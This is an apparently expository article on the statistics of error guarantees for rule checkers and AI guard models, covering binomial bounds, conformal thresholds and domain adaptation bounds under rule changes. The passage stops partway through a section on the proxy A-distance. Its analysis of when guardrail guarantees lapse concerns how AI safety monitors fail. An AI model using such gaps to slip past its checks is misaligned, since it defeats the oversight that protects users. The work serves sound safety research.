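# Can safety guarantees learned on one set of rules transfer to new rules?

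## What does an error guarantee on a rule checker assume?

A compliance checker is a model that decides whether a text, image or action breaks a rule. Online platforms use checkers on the posts and pictures that users upload. AI developers use them on chatbot requests and answers and on the actions of AI agents, and usually call them guard models or guardrails. Checkers make two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of violations that a checker fails to flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of compliant cases that it flags.

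Both rates come from labelled cases. People label each case as breaking the rule or not, the checker runs on the same cases, and someone counts the errors. With enough cases, the count supports an error guarantee, which is a statement that, under stated assumptions, an error rate stays below a stated level with a stated probability. But the labels reflect the rules in force when people assigned them. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the definition of an unsafe image differs between organisations, jurisdictions and cultures, and changes over time. Whether an old guarantee is still useful under a new rule depends on how the checker takes in its rules and on what the statistics behind the guarantee assumed.

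### Checkers that read the rule and checkers that do not

Let x be a case, such as an image or a chat message, and r a rule, a single requirement or prohibition that the case can satisfy or violate. A policy is a set of rules enforced together, possibly with exceptions and conditions.

A fixed-taxonomy checker computes its score from the case alone, as a function s(x), with its rules built in by training. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), developers make one by collecting thousands of examples labelled safe or unsafe under a written policy and training a classifier on the labels. The classifier is never given the policy itself and learns only from similarities among the unsafe examples, so developers must retrain it when the policy changes.

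A policy-conditioned checker receives the text of the policy together with the case every time it runs. It computes s(x, r), where r can be a single rule or a whole policy. In *LPG* (2026), the checker takes the content x and a policy document of K items in ordinary language, and returns a verdict of safe or unsafe along with the numbers of the violated items. *AdaGuard* (2026), which applies the idea to records of what AI agents did, stresses that a rule's identifier has meaning only within the policy supplied. "Rule 3" may concern weapons in one deployment and refunds in the next. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes models limited to static harm categories from models that judge text against whatever policy a user writes.

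Many systems fall between fixed-taxonomy checkers and those that read a policy. In Piao and colleagues' comparison, Meta's Llama Guard has fourteen categories, some of which users can switch off, and LlavaGuard, an image checker, has nine, whose rules users can adjust but not add to. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) has a built-in category list, but users can supply policy text to change the criteria of existing categories. OpenAI acknowledges that a fixed-taxonomy classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its own policy-reading model, which is also slower and more expensive to run.

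### From a count of errors to a bound

Suppose the checker and its threshold are already fixed, and reviewers collect 300 fresh violations of the current rules. The checker passes 6 of them. The observed miss rate is 2%, but a different 300 violations would have given a different count, and the true rate could well be higher. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, explains how to work out how much higher. If each violation is an independent draw from the same source, the number of misses behaves like the number of heads in 300 tosses of a biased coin whose bias is the true miss rate p. The probability of seeing 6 misses or fewer is then

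Σ (j = 0 to 6) C(300, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(300 − j)

where C(300, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of 300. This probability falls as p rises, and at p ≈ 3.9% it reaches 5%. Any higher miss rate would make a result as good as 6 in 300 rarer still. So 3.9% is the exact binomial 95% upper bound. The 95% describes the procedure: if reviewers repeated the exercise many times with fresh violations, a bound computed this way would fall below the true miss rate at most 5% of the time.

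The exact calculation is worth doing. A square-root formula in the same tutorial turns 6 misses in 300 into a bound of 9.1%, which is valid but loose. The familiar rule of adding two standard errors is more dangerous because it gives a bound that is too low. For the same data it gives 3.6%, while the exact bound at the matching confidence of 97.5% is 4.3%. After zero misses in 300 it gives an upper bound of zero, while the exact 95% bound is 1.0%.

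Langford's one procedural condition is that the checker, including its threshold, must be fixed before anyone looks at the test cases. If a team tries forty thresholds on the same 300 violations and keeps the one with the fewest misses, it can't claim the 3.9% figure, because it used those violations to choose the threshold.

### Choosing the threshold with the same data

Most teams do want labelled cases to choose the threshold for them. Split conformal prediction is a way to do this and still have a guarantee. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give the general method, which returns a set of labels that remain plausible for each new case. For a checker that should miss at most a share α of violations, it comes down to four steps:

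1. Train the checker on one body of data and freeze it. Its score should be higher for more suspicious cases.
2. Score n fresh violations that played no part in training. They are the calibration set.
3. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest and take the k-th lowest as the threshold, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. For α = 5% and n = 300, α(n + 1) is 15.05, so the threshold is the fifteenth-lowest score.
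4. From then on, flag every case that scores at or above the threshold.

The proof ranks the next violation's score among the scores of the 300 violations in the calibration set. If all 301 violations were equally likely to arrive in any order, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 301 ranks. The checker misses the new violation only if its score is among the lowest 15, which has probability 15/301, or 4.98%. Ties between scores can only lower that probability. The proof doesn't assume that the checker is accurate. A poor checker gets a low threshold and raises many false alarms, but its probability of missing the next violation is still below 5%.

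The checker is calibrated on violations alone because the basic conformal guarantee covers all cases together. If only 2% of cases are violations, a checker that passes everything is right 98% of the time, so it would satisfy a 95% guarantee while missing every violation. Calibrating on violations alone gives a stricter guarantee, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call label-conditional coverage. The same approach works equally well for bounding false alarms. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) does this by calibrating an email filter on legitimate messages only.

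The 5% is an average in two respects. First, it is an average over the calibration sets that the team might have drawn. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) objects to the usual conformal guarantee for this reason, since a hospital has only one calibration set and may have drawn an unlucky one. If the draws are independent and the threshold is the fifteenth-lowest score among 300 violations, the true miss rate follows a Beta distribution with a mean of 4.98% and a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. The true miss rate is therefore above 5% for a little under half of all possible calibration sets.

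The team can fix this by using a more cautious rank. If it sets the threshold at the ninth-lowest score instead of the fifteenth, the true miss rate is at most 5% in at least 95% of calibration sets. Eight of the 300 violations then fall below the threshold, and the exact binomial bound for 8 misses in 300 is 4.8%, so the two methods agree. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026), which controls the miss rate of camera-based fire alarms, credits this way of choosing a rank to Tong and colleagues. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) suggests the cautious version where a single violation would do serious harm and calibration cases are plentiful. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) gives this kind of guarantee for checkers that return only a verdict, without a score. It searches possible system prompts for one whose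 miss rate it can certify below α with probability at least 1 − δ.

Whatever rank the team chooses, the guarantee also averages over future violations. If one rule accounts for 4% of all violations and the checker misses every one of them, the overall miss rate can still be under 5%. A guarantee for a policy of twenty rules applies to violations of all twenty combined, in the same proportions as in the calibration set. To get a guarantee for each rule, the team has to calibrate on each rule separately.

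### Accuracy and calibrated confidence are different things

An error guarantee is easily confused with high accuracy or calibrated confidence. A checker has high accuracy if it made few errors on some test. Its confidence is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that it is right in about 90% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. Predictions are grouped into bins by confidence, and the error is the average gap between mean confidence and the share correct in each bin, weighted by bin size.

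A checker can be accurate but badly calibrated. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on twelve datasets and found most of them overconfident. On jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% (F1 combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that are correct). But its expected calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, was 34.9%.

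A guarantee also doesn't need calibrated confidence. The rank argument uses only the order of the scores, so a checker that outputs 0.9 where it should output 0.7 ends up with a different threshold. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) tested this on a system that chooses which inputs a simpler model may handle. Recalibrating the system's scores cut the expected calibration error from 0.18 to 0.06. The risk bound held with and without recalibration, and the share of inputs routed to the simpler model changed by at most 2.5 percentage points.

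The email experiments of Bista and colleagues illustrate the reverse mistake, treating calibrated confidence as if it were a guarantee. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 for the probability that a message was phishing and aimed for a false alarm rate of 1%. A threshold tuned on validation data gave 4.0%. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression, two standard ways to recalibrate confidence, also gave 4.0%, because the model returned only eleven distinct scores and neither method can change their order. The conformal threshold gave 0.8%, but it raised the miss rate from 6.2% to 12.5%. With GPT-4o, the same procedure brought false alarms down to 0.1% and raised the miss rate to 43.6%. Bista and colleagues would reject the scorer at that point, even though the guarantee on false alarms was valid.

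### The assumption underneath

Every guarantee so far requires the calibration and future cases to be exchangeable, meaning that together they would have been equally probable in any order. Independent draws from one fixed source are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from one pool. The average guarantee needs only exchangeability, but the binomial bound and the cautious version of the conformal threshold need the stronger condition of independent draws. All of Langford's results rest on independence, which he calls the only unverifiable assumption in his model.

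The exchangeability assumption can fail even when the rule stays the same. Bista and colleagues calibrated a BERT classifier, a small language model trained for the task, on legitimate mail from the Enron corpus and then ran it on legitimate mail from another public collection, SpamAssassin. Its false alarm rate was 2.1%, compared with 1.1% when the calibration and test mail came from the same source. The target was 1%. GPT-4o, calibrated on SpamAssassin and run on Enron, reached 1.7%, while Claude stayed under 1% in both directions. A checker may therefore still make few errors when exchangeability fails, but the guarantee no longer gives a reason to expect that.

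A weaker guarantee holds when future cases differ slightly from the calibration cases. If the two come from distributions at total variation distance ε (the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event), the error rate is at most α + ε. With α at 1% and ε at 2%, the bound is 3%. This is useful only if ε is known to be small.

### What a new rule changes

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark with 28 image policies, each written both in prose and as a logical formula over facts about the image. The family policy blocks exposed genitals, explicitly including in medical or educational contexts. The medical policy blocks them unless the image is medical or educational. The family policy therefore blocks an anatomy textbook photograph that shows exposed genitals, while the medical policy permits it. A flip pair is one case with two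 rules that require different decisions. In the benchmark, 262 of the 265 images form flip pairs, since they appear both with policies that block them and with policies that pass them.

Now let a platform calibrate a checker under the family policy and switch to the medical one. For a fixed-taxonomy checker the input is x, the photograph, and its correct label has gone from violation to compliant. Statisticians call this concept shift, a change in the correct label for the same case. The checker's output is the same before and after, so it must be wrong under one of the two policies. If q is the share of cases whose correct label flips, the checker errs on each of those cases under exactly one policy, and so

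error under old policy + error under new policy ≥ q.

If a checker does not read the policy, the better it was under the old policy, the worse it will be under the new one. Piao and colleagues had people label one set of images under five policies. The most permissive policy makes no image unsafe, and the most restrictive makes 59% unsafe. The error rates of any such checker under those two policies must add up to at least 59%.

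Moving the threshold does not always help. Song and colleagues' general social-media policy exempts art from its ban on exposed genitals, but its formula has no medical exemption, so it passes a classical nude painting and blocks an anatomical photograph. The medical policy passes the photograph and blocks the painting. A checker that uses the same score s(x) for both policies cannot get all four decisions right with any pair of thresholds, because the photograph would have to score above the painting for the first policy and below it for the second.

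For a policy-conditioned checker, whose input is the pair (x, r), the same switch is covariate shift, meaning that the cases change but the correct label for each case does not. The photograph is a violation when paired with the family rule and compliant when paired with the medical rule, both before and after the switch. The switch changes only which pairs the checker receives. *SingGuard* (2026) builds its training data on this principle, labelling the same content differently under different active rules. Reading the rule makes it possible to be right on both members of a flip pair, which no function of x alone can do. Current models realise this advantage only in part. *LPG* warns that a model reasoning freely tends to skim the policy and fall back on what its earlier training treated as unsafe, and to that extent s(x, r) behaves like a checker s(x) that never sees the rule.

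The guarantee does not carry over to the new rule in either case. The policy-conditioned checker's calibration set contains pairs with the old rules but none with the new one. Exchangeability fails completely, because the event "the rule is the medical one" had probability 0 during calibration and has probability 1 afterwards. The total variation distance between the two distributions of pairs is therefore 1, and the bound α + ε exceeds 100%. The distance between the checker's scores on violations may be much smaller, but measuring it requires labelled violations of the new rule. Calibrating each rule separately doesn't help either, because with no violations of the new rule, α(n + 1) rounds down to zero, no threshold exists, and the procedure can meet the guarantee only by flagging everything.

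Treating a change of rules as covariate shift instead of concept shift also requires the text of the rule to determine the label. It often nearly does, but the social-media policy just described lists medical content as allowed in its prose, while its formula blocks the anatomical photograph. A careful reader of the prose could either allow or block it. When Song and colleagues had people judge images blind under the written policies, they agreed with the benchmark's labels 88% of the time on the policies used in training and 90% on the held-out ones. If two enforcers read the same words differently and give the same pair (x, r) two labels, the problem is concept shift again.

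### Five grades of novelty

A "new rule" can be anything from a copy-edit of an existing rule to a rule about something no checker has handled before. The table sorts new rules into five grades by how much of the old labelled evidence still applies to them.

| Grade | What is new | Example | What old labels still tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New wording | The same requirement in other words | "No exposed genitals" becomes "intimate parts must be covered" | Every label stands |
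| 2. Moved boundary | A stricter or looser line within a known concept | Swimwear, once allowed, is now blocked | Labels stand except between the old line and the new |
| 3. New exception or combination | Known concepts joined in a new way | Exposed genitals are blocked unless the image is medical | Labels stand except where the new condition applies |
| 4. New subject area | A familiar concept that no old rule covered | A checker calibrated on nudity must now find licence plates | Nothing directly |
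| 5. Newly defined concepts | A term that means what the policy text says it means | "Content unbecoming", which includes images that glorify sadness | Nothing directly, and the everyday sense of the words may mislead |

The order concerns evidence and doesn't establish whether checkers actually make more errors at each step up. Rewording a rule doesn't affect a fixed-taxonomy checker or its guarantee, because the checker never read the old wording. For a policy-conditioned checker, the reworded rule is a new input, so strictly speaking its guarantee lapses at grade 1. From grade 3 on, the policy-conditioned checker has the advantage because it at least has the new rule's text to work from. The fixed-taxonomy checker may need to rank cases in an order that its single score does not allow, and at grades 4 and 5 it may have no relevant score.

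The switch from the family policy to the medical one is mainly grade 3, with some grade 2 because the medical policy also permits swimwear. Real policy changes are often mixed like this, and a test on "unseen" policies may test less than its name suggests. Song and colleagues' twelve held-out policies stay within the seven risk categories covered by their training policies, so they mostly test moved boundaries and new exceptions. The phrase "content unbecoming" comes from one of Piao and colleagues' five policies, the most restrictive of which also prohibits any image of a kiss.

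## What do domain adaptation bounds say about a new rule?

The total variation bound is uninformative for a new rule because it counts every possible event, including the event that the rule is new. Domain adaptation theory studies models trained on labelled data from one distribution, the source, and used on cases from another, the target. A standard example is a spam filter trained on one person's mail and installed for someone else. The theory has a less strict distance, which counts only differences that could matter to a given class of models. The papers behind the theory don't discuss checkers that read rules, but their theorems hold for any kind of input, including a pair (x, r) of a case and a rule.

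### The bound and its proof

The best-known result is that of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns a class H of models, such as all linear classifiers on a fixed set of features, or all the networks that a training procedure could produce. For every model h in H,

err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH + λ

where err_S(h) and err_T(h) are the model's error rates on the source and the target.

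The middle term comes from the HΔH-divergence, which compares how often two models in the class disagree on source cases with how often they disagree on target cases. Here, d is the largest difference between these two rates for any pair of models. Ben-David and colleagues define d_HΔH as twice d and then halve it in the bound, while many later papers drop both factors. A team can estimate d from unlabelled cases, because measuring how often two models disagree does not require the correct labels.

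The last term, λ, is the joint error, the lowest sum of source and target error that any single model in H achieves. The model that achieves it, h*, need not be the model in use, and the bound holds even if nobody finds h*. λ is small if at least one model in H would do well on both distributions. Measuring λ requires labels from the target distribution.

Suppose a checker moves from one platform to another that has the same rule. It errs on 4% of the first platform's images. The largest difference d is 10 percentage points. The model h* would err on 0.5% of images on the first platform and 1.5% on the second, so λ is 2%. The bound is then 4% + 10% + 2% = 16%. The proof compares the checker with h*:

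1. Wherever the checker and h* disagree, at least one of them is wrong. On the first platform they are wrong on 4% and 0.5% of images, so they disagree on at most 4.5%.
2. The move raises the rate of disagreement between any two models by at most 10 points. On the second platform, the checker and h* therefore disagree on at most 14.5% of images.
3. Wherever the checker is wrong on the second platform, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. Since h* is wrong on 1.5% of images, the checker is wrong on at most 16%.

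In symbols, with dis for the rate of disagreement,

err_T(h) ≤ err_T(h*) + dis_T(h, h*) ≤ err_T(h*) + dis_S(h, h*) + d ≤ err_T(h*) + err_S(h*) + err_S(h) + d

The outer two steps are the triangle inequality, and the first and second terms at the end add up to λ.

The 16% is an upper limit, and the checker may well still err on 4% of images or fewer. The bound also covers a checker that nobody has adapted to the target. In the lecture slides *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David (2012) remarks that results of this kind indicate when domain adaptation is not needed.

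All of these are true rates, and a team has only samples. For a fixed checker, the exact binomial bound takes care of the source error. The divergence needs a correction of its own, because someone has to estimate it for all pairs of models at once. With m unlabelled cases from each side and confidence 1 − δ, the theorem adds

4 √( (2V ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m )

V is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of cases that its models can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers on k features, it is k + 1. The 4 could be reduced to 2, because the lemma behind the theorem bounds the full divergence and the theorem uses half of it. Even with the 2, the correction at 95% confidence is 34 percentage points for a linear classifier on 1,000 features with a million unlabelled cases from each side. A measured divergence of zero would then show only that d is at most 34%. For a neural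 network, V is at least roughly the number of weights, so a model with a billion weights would need hundreds of billions of unlabelled cases to bring the correction below 100%.

### Tighter versions

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extended the divergence to other ways of scoring mistakes. Their discrepancy distance is

disc_L = max over h, h′ in H of | E_S L(h′(x), h(x)) − E_T L(h′(x), h(x)) |

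where E_S and E_T are averages over the source and the target, and L is a loss function, which sets the penalty when one model's output differs from another's. If L is 1 for a disagreement and 0 otherwise, disc_L equals d. For a checker that only flags or passes, the distance itself is therefore no tighter, but two other things improve. The correction for finite samples uses Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the class can fit random labels on the cases actually collected, and this often gives a smaller number than the worst-case VC dimension. The bound also has a different form:

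err_T(h) ≤ err_T(h_T*) + dis_S(h, h_S*) + d + dis_S(h_S*, h_T*)

where h_S* and h_T* are the best models in the class on the source and on the target. To see the gain, take a class with a single model that errs on 5% of cases everywhere. A model never disagrees with itself, so d is 0. The original bound counts the same 5% three times, once as source error and twice in λ, and gives 15%. The new form gives 5%, which is the true rate. Mansour and colleagues note that neither bound is better in every case. Theirs also requires target labels, since without them nobody can tell how good h_T* is.

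The second step of the proof compares h* with only one other model, the checker in use. The original divergence lets both models vary, which is more than the proof needs. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation*, hold the checker h fixed and define the disparity discrepancy as

d_h = max over h′ in H of ( dis_T(h′, h) − dis_S(h′, h) )

This is never larger than d and can replace it in the bound. If the 10-point gap in the example came from two models too poor to deploy, and the largest increase in disagreement with the actual checker was 6 points, the bound would drop from 16% to 12%. Zhang and colleagues wanted a distance that a training algorithm could minimise, and searching over one model is easier than searching over two. Their version also suits certification, where the checker is already fixed.

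Tightening the divergence term leaves λ unchanged. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) tabulates the bounds published up to then, and most of them contain a term that nobody can estimate without target labels.

### A checker that cannot see the rule

A hypothetical health website has the rule "no exposed genitals". Exposed genitals appear in 32% of its images, made up of 30% that are medical or educational and 2% that are not. The site then adds "unless the image is medical or educational" to the rule. The images stay the same, but the correct label for 30% of them changes from violating to allowed.

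For a checker that receives only the image, the source and target inputs are identical. Any two models disagree equally often before and after the change, so d is 0 for every class of models. But the error rates of any such checker under the two rules add up to at least the share of reversed labels, so λ is at least 30%. A checker with 4% error under the old rule therefore gets a bound of at least 34% on its error under the new rule.

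This bound is close to the checker's real error under the new rule, which is between 26% and 34%. The exact figure depends on how many of the checker's old mistakes were on reversed images, where they now count as correct. A team watching only unlabelled images would have no warning, because the new rule changes only λ and the measured divergence would be zero.

A larger model wouldn't help either, because no function of the image alone can satisfy both of these rules. Zhang and colleagues point out that λ can be quite small if the class is rich enough, but that assumes one function of the input can be right on both source and target.

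### A checker that reads the rule

A policy-conditioned checker takes the rule as input, so it can be right under both rules. If the best model in the class errs on 1% of pairs with the old rule and 1% of pairs with the new one, λ is 2%, compared with at least 30% when the checker doesn't see the rule.

It has also made the divergence as large as possible. Let h be the checker in use, and let h′ be a model that copies h whenever the text lacks the word "unless" and gives the opposite verdict whenever the text contains it. Their rate of disagreement is 0% under the old rule and 100% under the new one. If the class contains both, d is 100%, and the bound is 4% + 100% + 2% = 106%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%. The disparity discrepancy, which holds h fixed, is also 100% because of h′. It is easy to fine-tune a language model to reverse its answers when a certain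 word appears, so any class rich enough to describe today's policy-conditioned checkers will contain something like h′.

Despite that result, the checker may apply the exception perfectly under the new rule. The divergence is large because some other model in the class behaves well under the old rule and terribly under the new one, and the bound doesn't account for how unlikely training is to produce such a model.

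The divergence thus depends on the class as well as on the data. Redko and colleagues give an example of mixed source and target samples that a linear classifier cannot tell apart but a nonlinear one separates fairly well, so the divergence is larger for the richer class. When the rule changes, a natural way to reduce the divergence is to restrict the class so that models cannot use the rule's text merely to recognise that the rule is new.

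Suppose the checker has a fixed detector for exposed genitals, which flags 32% of images, and a trainable detector for medical or educational content. Fixed code combines their outputs according to the rule. All models in this class share the genitals detector, so they give the same verdicts under the old rule. Under the new rule, two models can disagree only on the 32% of images that this detector flags, so d is 32%. All models in the class now have the same 4% source error, so λ is at least 4%. If the best one errs on 2% of images under the new rule, λ is 6% and the bound becomes 4% + 32% + 6% = 42%.

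This bound is no longer vacuous, but it is higher than the 34% that a checker unable to see the rule could obtain. To get below 34%, the team has to restrict the medical detector too. If the class contains only medical detectors that differ from each other on at most 3% of images, d falls to 3% and the bound falls to 13%.

| Class of checkers | d | λ | Bound, given 4% source error |
|---|---|---|---|
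| Cannot see the rule | 0% | at least 30% | at least 34% |
| Reads the rule, unrestricted | 100% | 2% | 106% |
| Fixed genitals detector, any medical detector | 32% | 6% | 42% |
| Fixed genitals detector, medical detectors that differ on at most 3% of images | 3% | 6% | 13% |

However, the final restriction needs a justification, and it cannot be justified with data from the old rule, because the medical detector never affected a verdict under that rule. Somebody would have to test the detector on labelled medical and non-medical images. After that test, the bound is no longer needed, and neither are its divergence and λ terms. The checker is wrong under the new rule only if at least one of its detectors is wrong, so its error rate is at most the sum of theirs. If the genitals detector errs on 4% of these images and the medical detector on 3%, the checker errs on at most 7%.

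That is the most useful result of restricting the class, but it covers only a checker that combines separately tested detectors, under a rule whose concepts all have a detector. A language model that reads the rule and returns a verdict has no such structure. Restricting the class by training instead of by design is also risky, because a model trained to make source and target look alike has a lower d but may have a higher λ. Zhao et al., in *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation*, prove a lower bound on the joint error of such methods.

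### Total error hides missed violations

Even the 7% bound on total error is of little use for safety. Only 2% of the site's images violate the new rule, so a checker that passes every image has a total error of 2%, which would satisfy even a 4% bound.

In general, if a share π of cases are violations, the misses alone make up π times the miss rate of all cases. An error rate of at most e therefore gives

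miss rate ≤ e / π and false alarm rate ≤ e / (1 − π)

With π at 2%, guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 5% requires e to be 0.1% or lower. The source error, the divergence, λ and the finite-sample correction would together have to add up to no more than that. False alarms are easier to bound because nearly all cases are compliant, so a total error of 7% caps the false alarm rate at about 7.1%. When violations are rare, a domain adaptation bound therefore mostly limits false alarms.

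The obvious repair is to apply the theorem to violations alone, with violations of the old rule as the source and violations of the new rule as the target. Error on these cases is simply the miss rate. λ even disappears if the class contains the model that flags everything, because that model makes no mistakes on violations of either rule. (Zhang and colleagues assume that their class contains constant models of this kind.) The bound becomes

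miss rate under new rule ≤ miss rate under old rule + d among violations

But to estimate d among violations, the team first has to identify them by labelling the new cases under the new rule. Once it has 300 violations, it can run the checker on them and count the misses. The theorem then adds nothing, because the team can compute a binomial bound on the miss rate directly from that count, without a divergence or a class of models.

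### Small divergence alone is not enough, and neither is small λ

The bound covers a checker trained on the source alone. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that in general no algorithm can do without either of the bound's terms, even with any number of labelled source cases and unlabelled target cases. The theorems assume covariate shift, meaning that each case has the same correct label in source and target.

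The construction for a small divergence without a small λ uses evenly spaced points on a line, numbered in order. The odd points form the source and are all labelled 0, while the even points form the target. The class contains the threshold models, which output 1 to the left of some position and 0 to the right. Two thresholds disagree only on the stretch between them, where the numbers of odd and even points differ by at most one. With 1,000 points of each kind, the divergence d is therefore 0.1%.

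The even points could all be labelled 1 or all be labelled 0. Both possibilities agree with every source label, and both satisfy covariate shift because no point belongs to both source and target. The algorithm receives the same data in either case, so it produces the same model. On each even point, that model is right under one possibility and wrong under the other, so its two error rates add up to 100% and at least one of them is 50% or more. λ is 99.9% if the even points are all 1 and zero if they are all 0, but nothing in the data distinguishes the two cases.

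In the companion theorem, λ is small and the divergence d is large. The source covers the interval from 0 to 1. Its labels are 1 up to 0.97, then 0 up to 0.99, then 1 again in the last hundredth. The target lies entirely in that last hundredth, on points interleaved with the source points, so covariate shift again imposes no constraint on its labels. If the target labels are all 1, the model that always answers 1 is perfect on the target and errs on 2% of the source. If they are all 0, a threshold at 0.97 is perfect on the target and errs on 1% of the source. So λ is at most 2% either way, but d is 99%, and the algorithm again cannot distinguish the two targets.

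The same construction shows how reweighting, which gives more weight to source cases that resemble the target, can fail. The source labels in the last hundredth are all 1, so a reweighted algorithm would predict 1 there. Those predictions would all be correct for one of the two targets and all wrong for the other. Without reweighting, the best threshold on the source predicts 0 there, which reverses the outcomes.

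The original bound shows that a small divergence and a small λ are together enough for low error under old rules to carry over to a new one. Covariate shift can't replace either condition. This matters for checkers that read the rule, because reading it turns a change of rule from concept shift into covariate shift. Reading the rule makes a correct checker possible, but the theorems show that it doesn't guarantee that low error under old rules will carry over.

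### How much data would it take?

One could hope for a guarantee under stronger assumptions. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, studied a situation that looks very favourable. Covariate shift holds. Every case is at least half as probable under the source as under the target, so the target has no region that the source leaves out. The algorithm also has a very small class of models, one of which is perfect on the target. Redko and colleagues state the theorem for the class that contains only "always 1" and "always 0", with a divergence of zero. Even so, no algorithm can reach error ε with failure probability δ in all such situations if the numbers of labelled source cases and unlabelled target cases together fall below

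√( (1 − 2(ε + δ)) · N )

where N is the number of possible cases and ε + δ is less than ½.

An example shows where the square root comes from. Half of all possible cases have label 1 and half have label 0. The source draws equally from all of them, while the target draws only from cases with one label, and the algorithm has to work out which label that is. A single labelled target case would be enough. Without one, the algorithm needs a case that appears in both the labelled source sample and the unlabelled target sample. Such an overlap becomes likely once the sample sizes approach the square root of N, the number of possible cases. The birthday problem works the same way, which is why a group of only 23 people is more likely than not to include two with the same birthday.

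With a trillion possible cases and both ε and δ at 5%, the minimum is about 890,000 cases. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ different 20-word messages, which raises the minimum to about 9 × 10²⁹ cases.

These numbers apply when similar cases need not have similar labels, which is too pessimistic for images or text. Another theorem by Ben-David and Urner, also covered in the survey, assumes that a constant L limits how fast labels change as the features change. The theorem replaces N with (L + 1)ᵏ, where k is the number of features. With 100 features and L = 2, the minimum is still about 6 × 10²³ cases. Ben-David and Urner also give methods that nearly match their lower bounds. Most of the cases these methods use can be unlabelled target cases, which are usually easy to get, but 10²³ is too many to collect.

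Once there are enough labelled cases for the new rule, including the old ones in training can make the result worse. Redko and colleagues describe an analysis of how to weight the two sets, in which the old cases stop being useful once there are about V / (d + λ)² new ones. For a linear classifier on 1,000 features, that is about 70,000 new labels if d + λ is 12%, and fewer than 1,000 if the divergence d is at its maximum of 100% and λ is 2%.

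### Two rules that no calibration case separates

Ordinary rules can reproduce the example of the odd and even points. Suppose a company calibrates a checker on images from a dating site, where nobody posts medical pictures. Rule A is "no exposed genitals". Rule B is "no exposed genitals unless the image is medical or educational". Every image on the dating site has the same label under both rules, so a calibration set of any size fits A and B equally well. On the health website, the two rules differ on 30% of images. For any checker trained only on the dating-site labels, the error rates on the health website under A and under B add up to at least 30%.

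The text of the rule removes this ambiguity. A checker given rule B has information that the calibration labels don't contain. The impossibility theorems don't apply to it in the same way, because the algorithms they cover receive no description of the target's labels. This is the best argument for expecting a policy-conditioned checker to transfer.

The rule's wording is still somewhat ambiguous. A photograph from a life-drawing class might count as educational, and so might an illustration in a sex-advice column. Suppose that 3% of the health website's images are borderline like these and show exposed genitals. Violations make up 2% of images on a broad reading, which allows the borderline ones, and 5% on a strict reading, which doesn't. If the site's moderators intend the strict reading, a checker that follows the broad one perfectly has a total error of only 3% but a miss rate of 60%.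 The dating-site images could not have revealed this problem, since none was borderline. A more precise text would help, such as one that lists life drawing explicitly, but each added definition introduces terms that may be ambiguous too. Song and colleagues' blind check also showed that people who read a written policy don't always arrive at the intended labels.

Another ambiguity lies in the checker, so no wording of the rule can remove it. Suppose one checker applies exceptions correctly and another ignores everything after "unless". If the old rules had no exceptions, or had exceptions that never applied to a calibration case, both checkers have the same scores, threshold and guarantee. Under rule B, the checker that ignores exceptions flags the 30% of the health website's images that are medical or educational. A new subject area can instead lead to missed violations. Two checkers may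 agree on every rule about nudity even though one applies the rule as written and the other looks for nudity whatever the rule says. If the new rule prohibits visible licence plates, the second checker passes every street scene that shows a plate but no nudity.

A language model's training gives some reason to expect the better of the two checkers in each pair. The training text contains the word "unless" many times, and a model that had learned to ignore it would do badly at many other tasks. The impossibility theorems leave out this kind of evidence, so they don't show that any particular checker will fail. They do show that a checker's low error rate under the old rules can't be the reason to expect it to succeed. Testing the checkers on a few labelled anatomical photographs under rule B would distinguish the one that applies exceptions from the one that ignores them.

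## Can the distance between old and new rules be measured, and does it predict errors?

The divergence in a domain adaptation bound can be computed without labels from the target. A team could therefore hope to measure how far a new rule is from the old ones before anyone labels a case under it, and to keep relying on the old error rates if the distance is small. Researchers have proposed many measures that might work, some comparing cases, some comparing texts, and some using the checker's outputs. A useful measure should work without labels under the new rule, because a team that has those labels can simply count the checker's errors. It should also change when the rule changes but the cases stay the same, as when the health website adds its medical exception.

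### Telling old cases from new ones

Computing the HΔH-divergence means searching over all pairs of models, which is impractical for any large class. The proxy A-distance needs only one extra classifier. The team mixes equal numbers of unlabelled source and target cases, trains a classifier on half of the mixture to tell which is which, and measures its error e on the other half. The distance is

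2(1 − 2e)

A classifier that can only guess has e = 0.5, which gives a distance of 0. An error of 0.25 gives a distance of 1, and an error of 0 gives the maximum, 2. The quantity in brackets, 1 − 2e, is the share of target cases that the classifier labels "target" minus the share of source cases that it labels "target". With e = 0.25, for example, it might label 75% of target cases and 25% of source cases "target", a difference of 50 percentage points.

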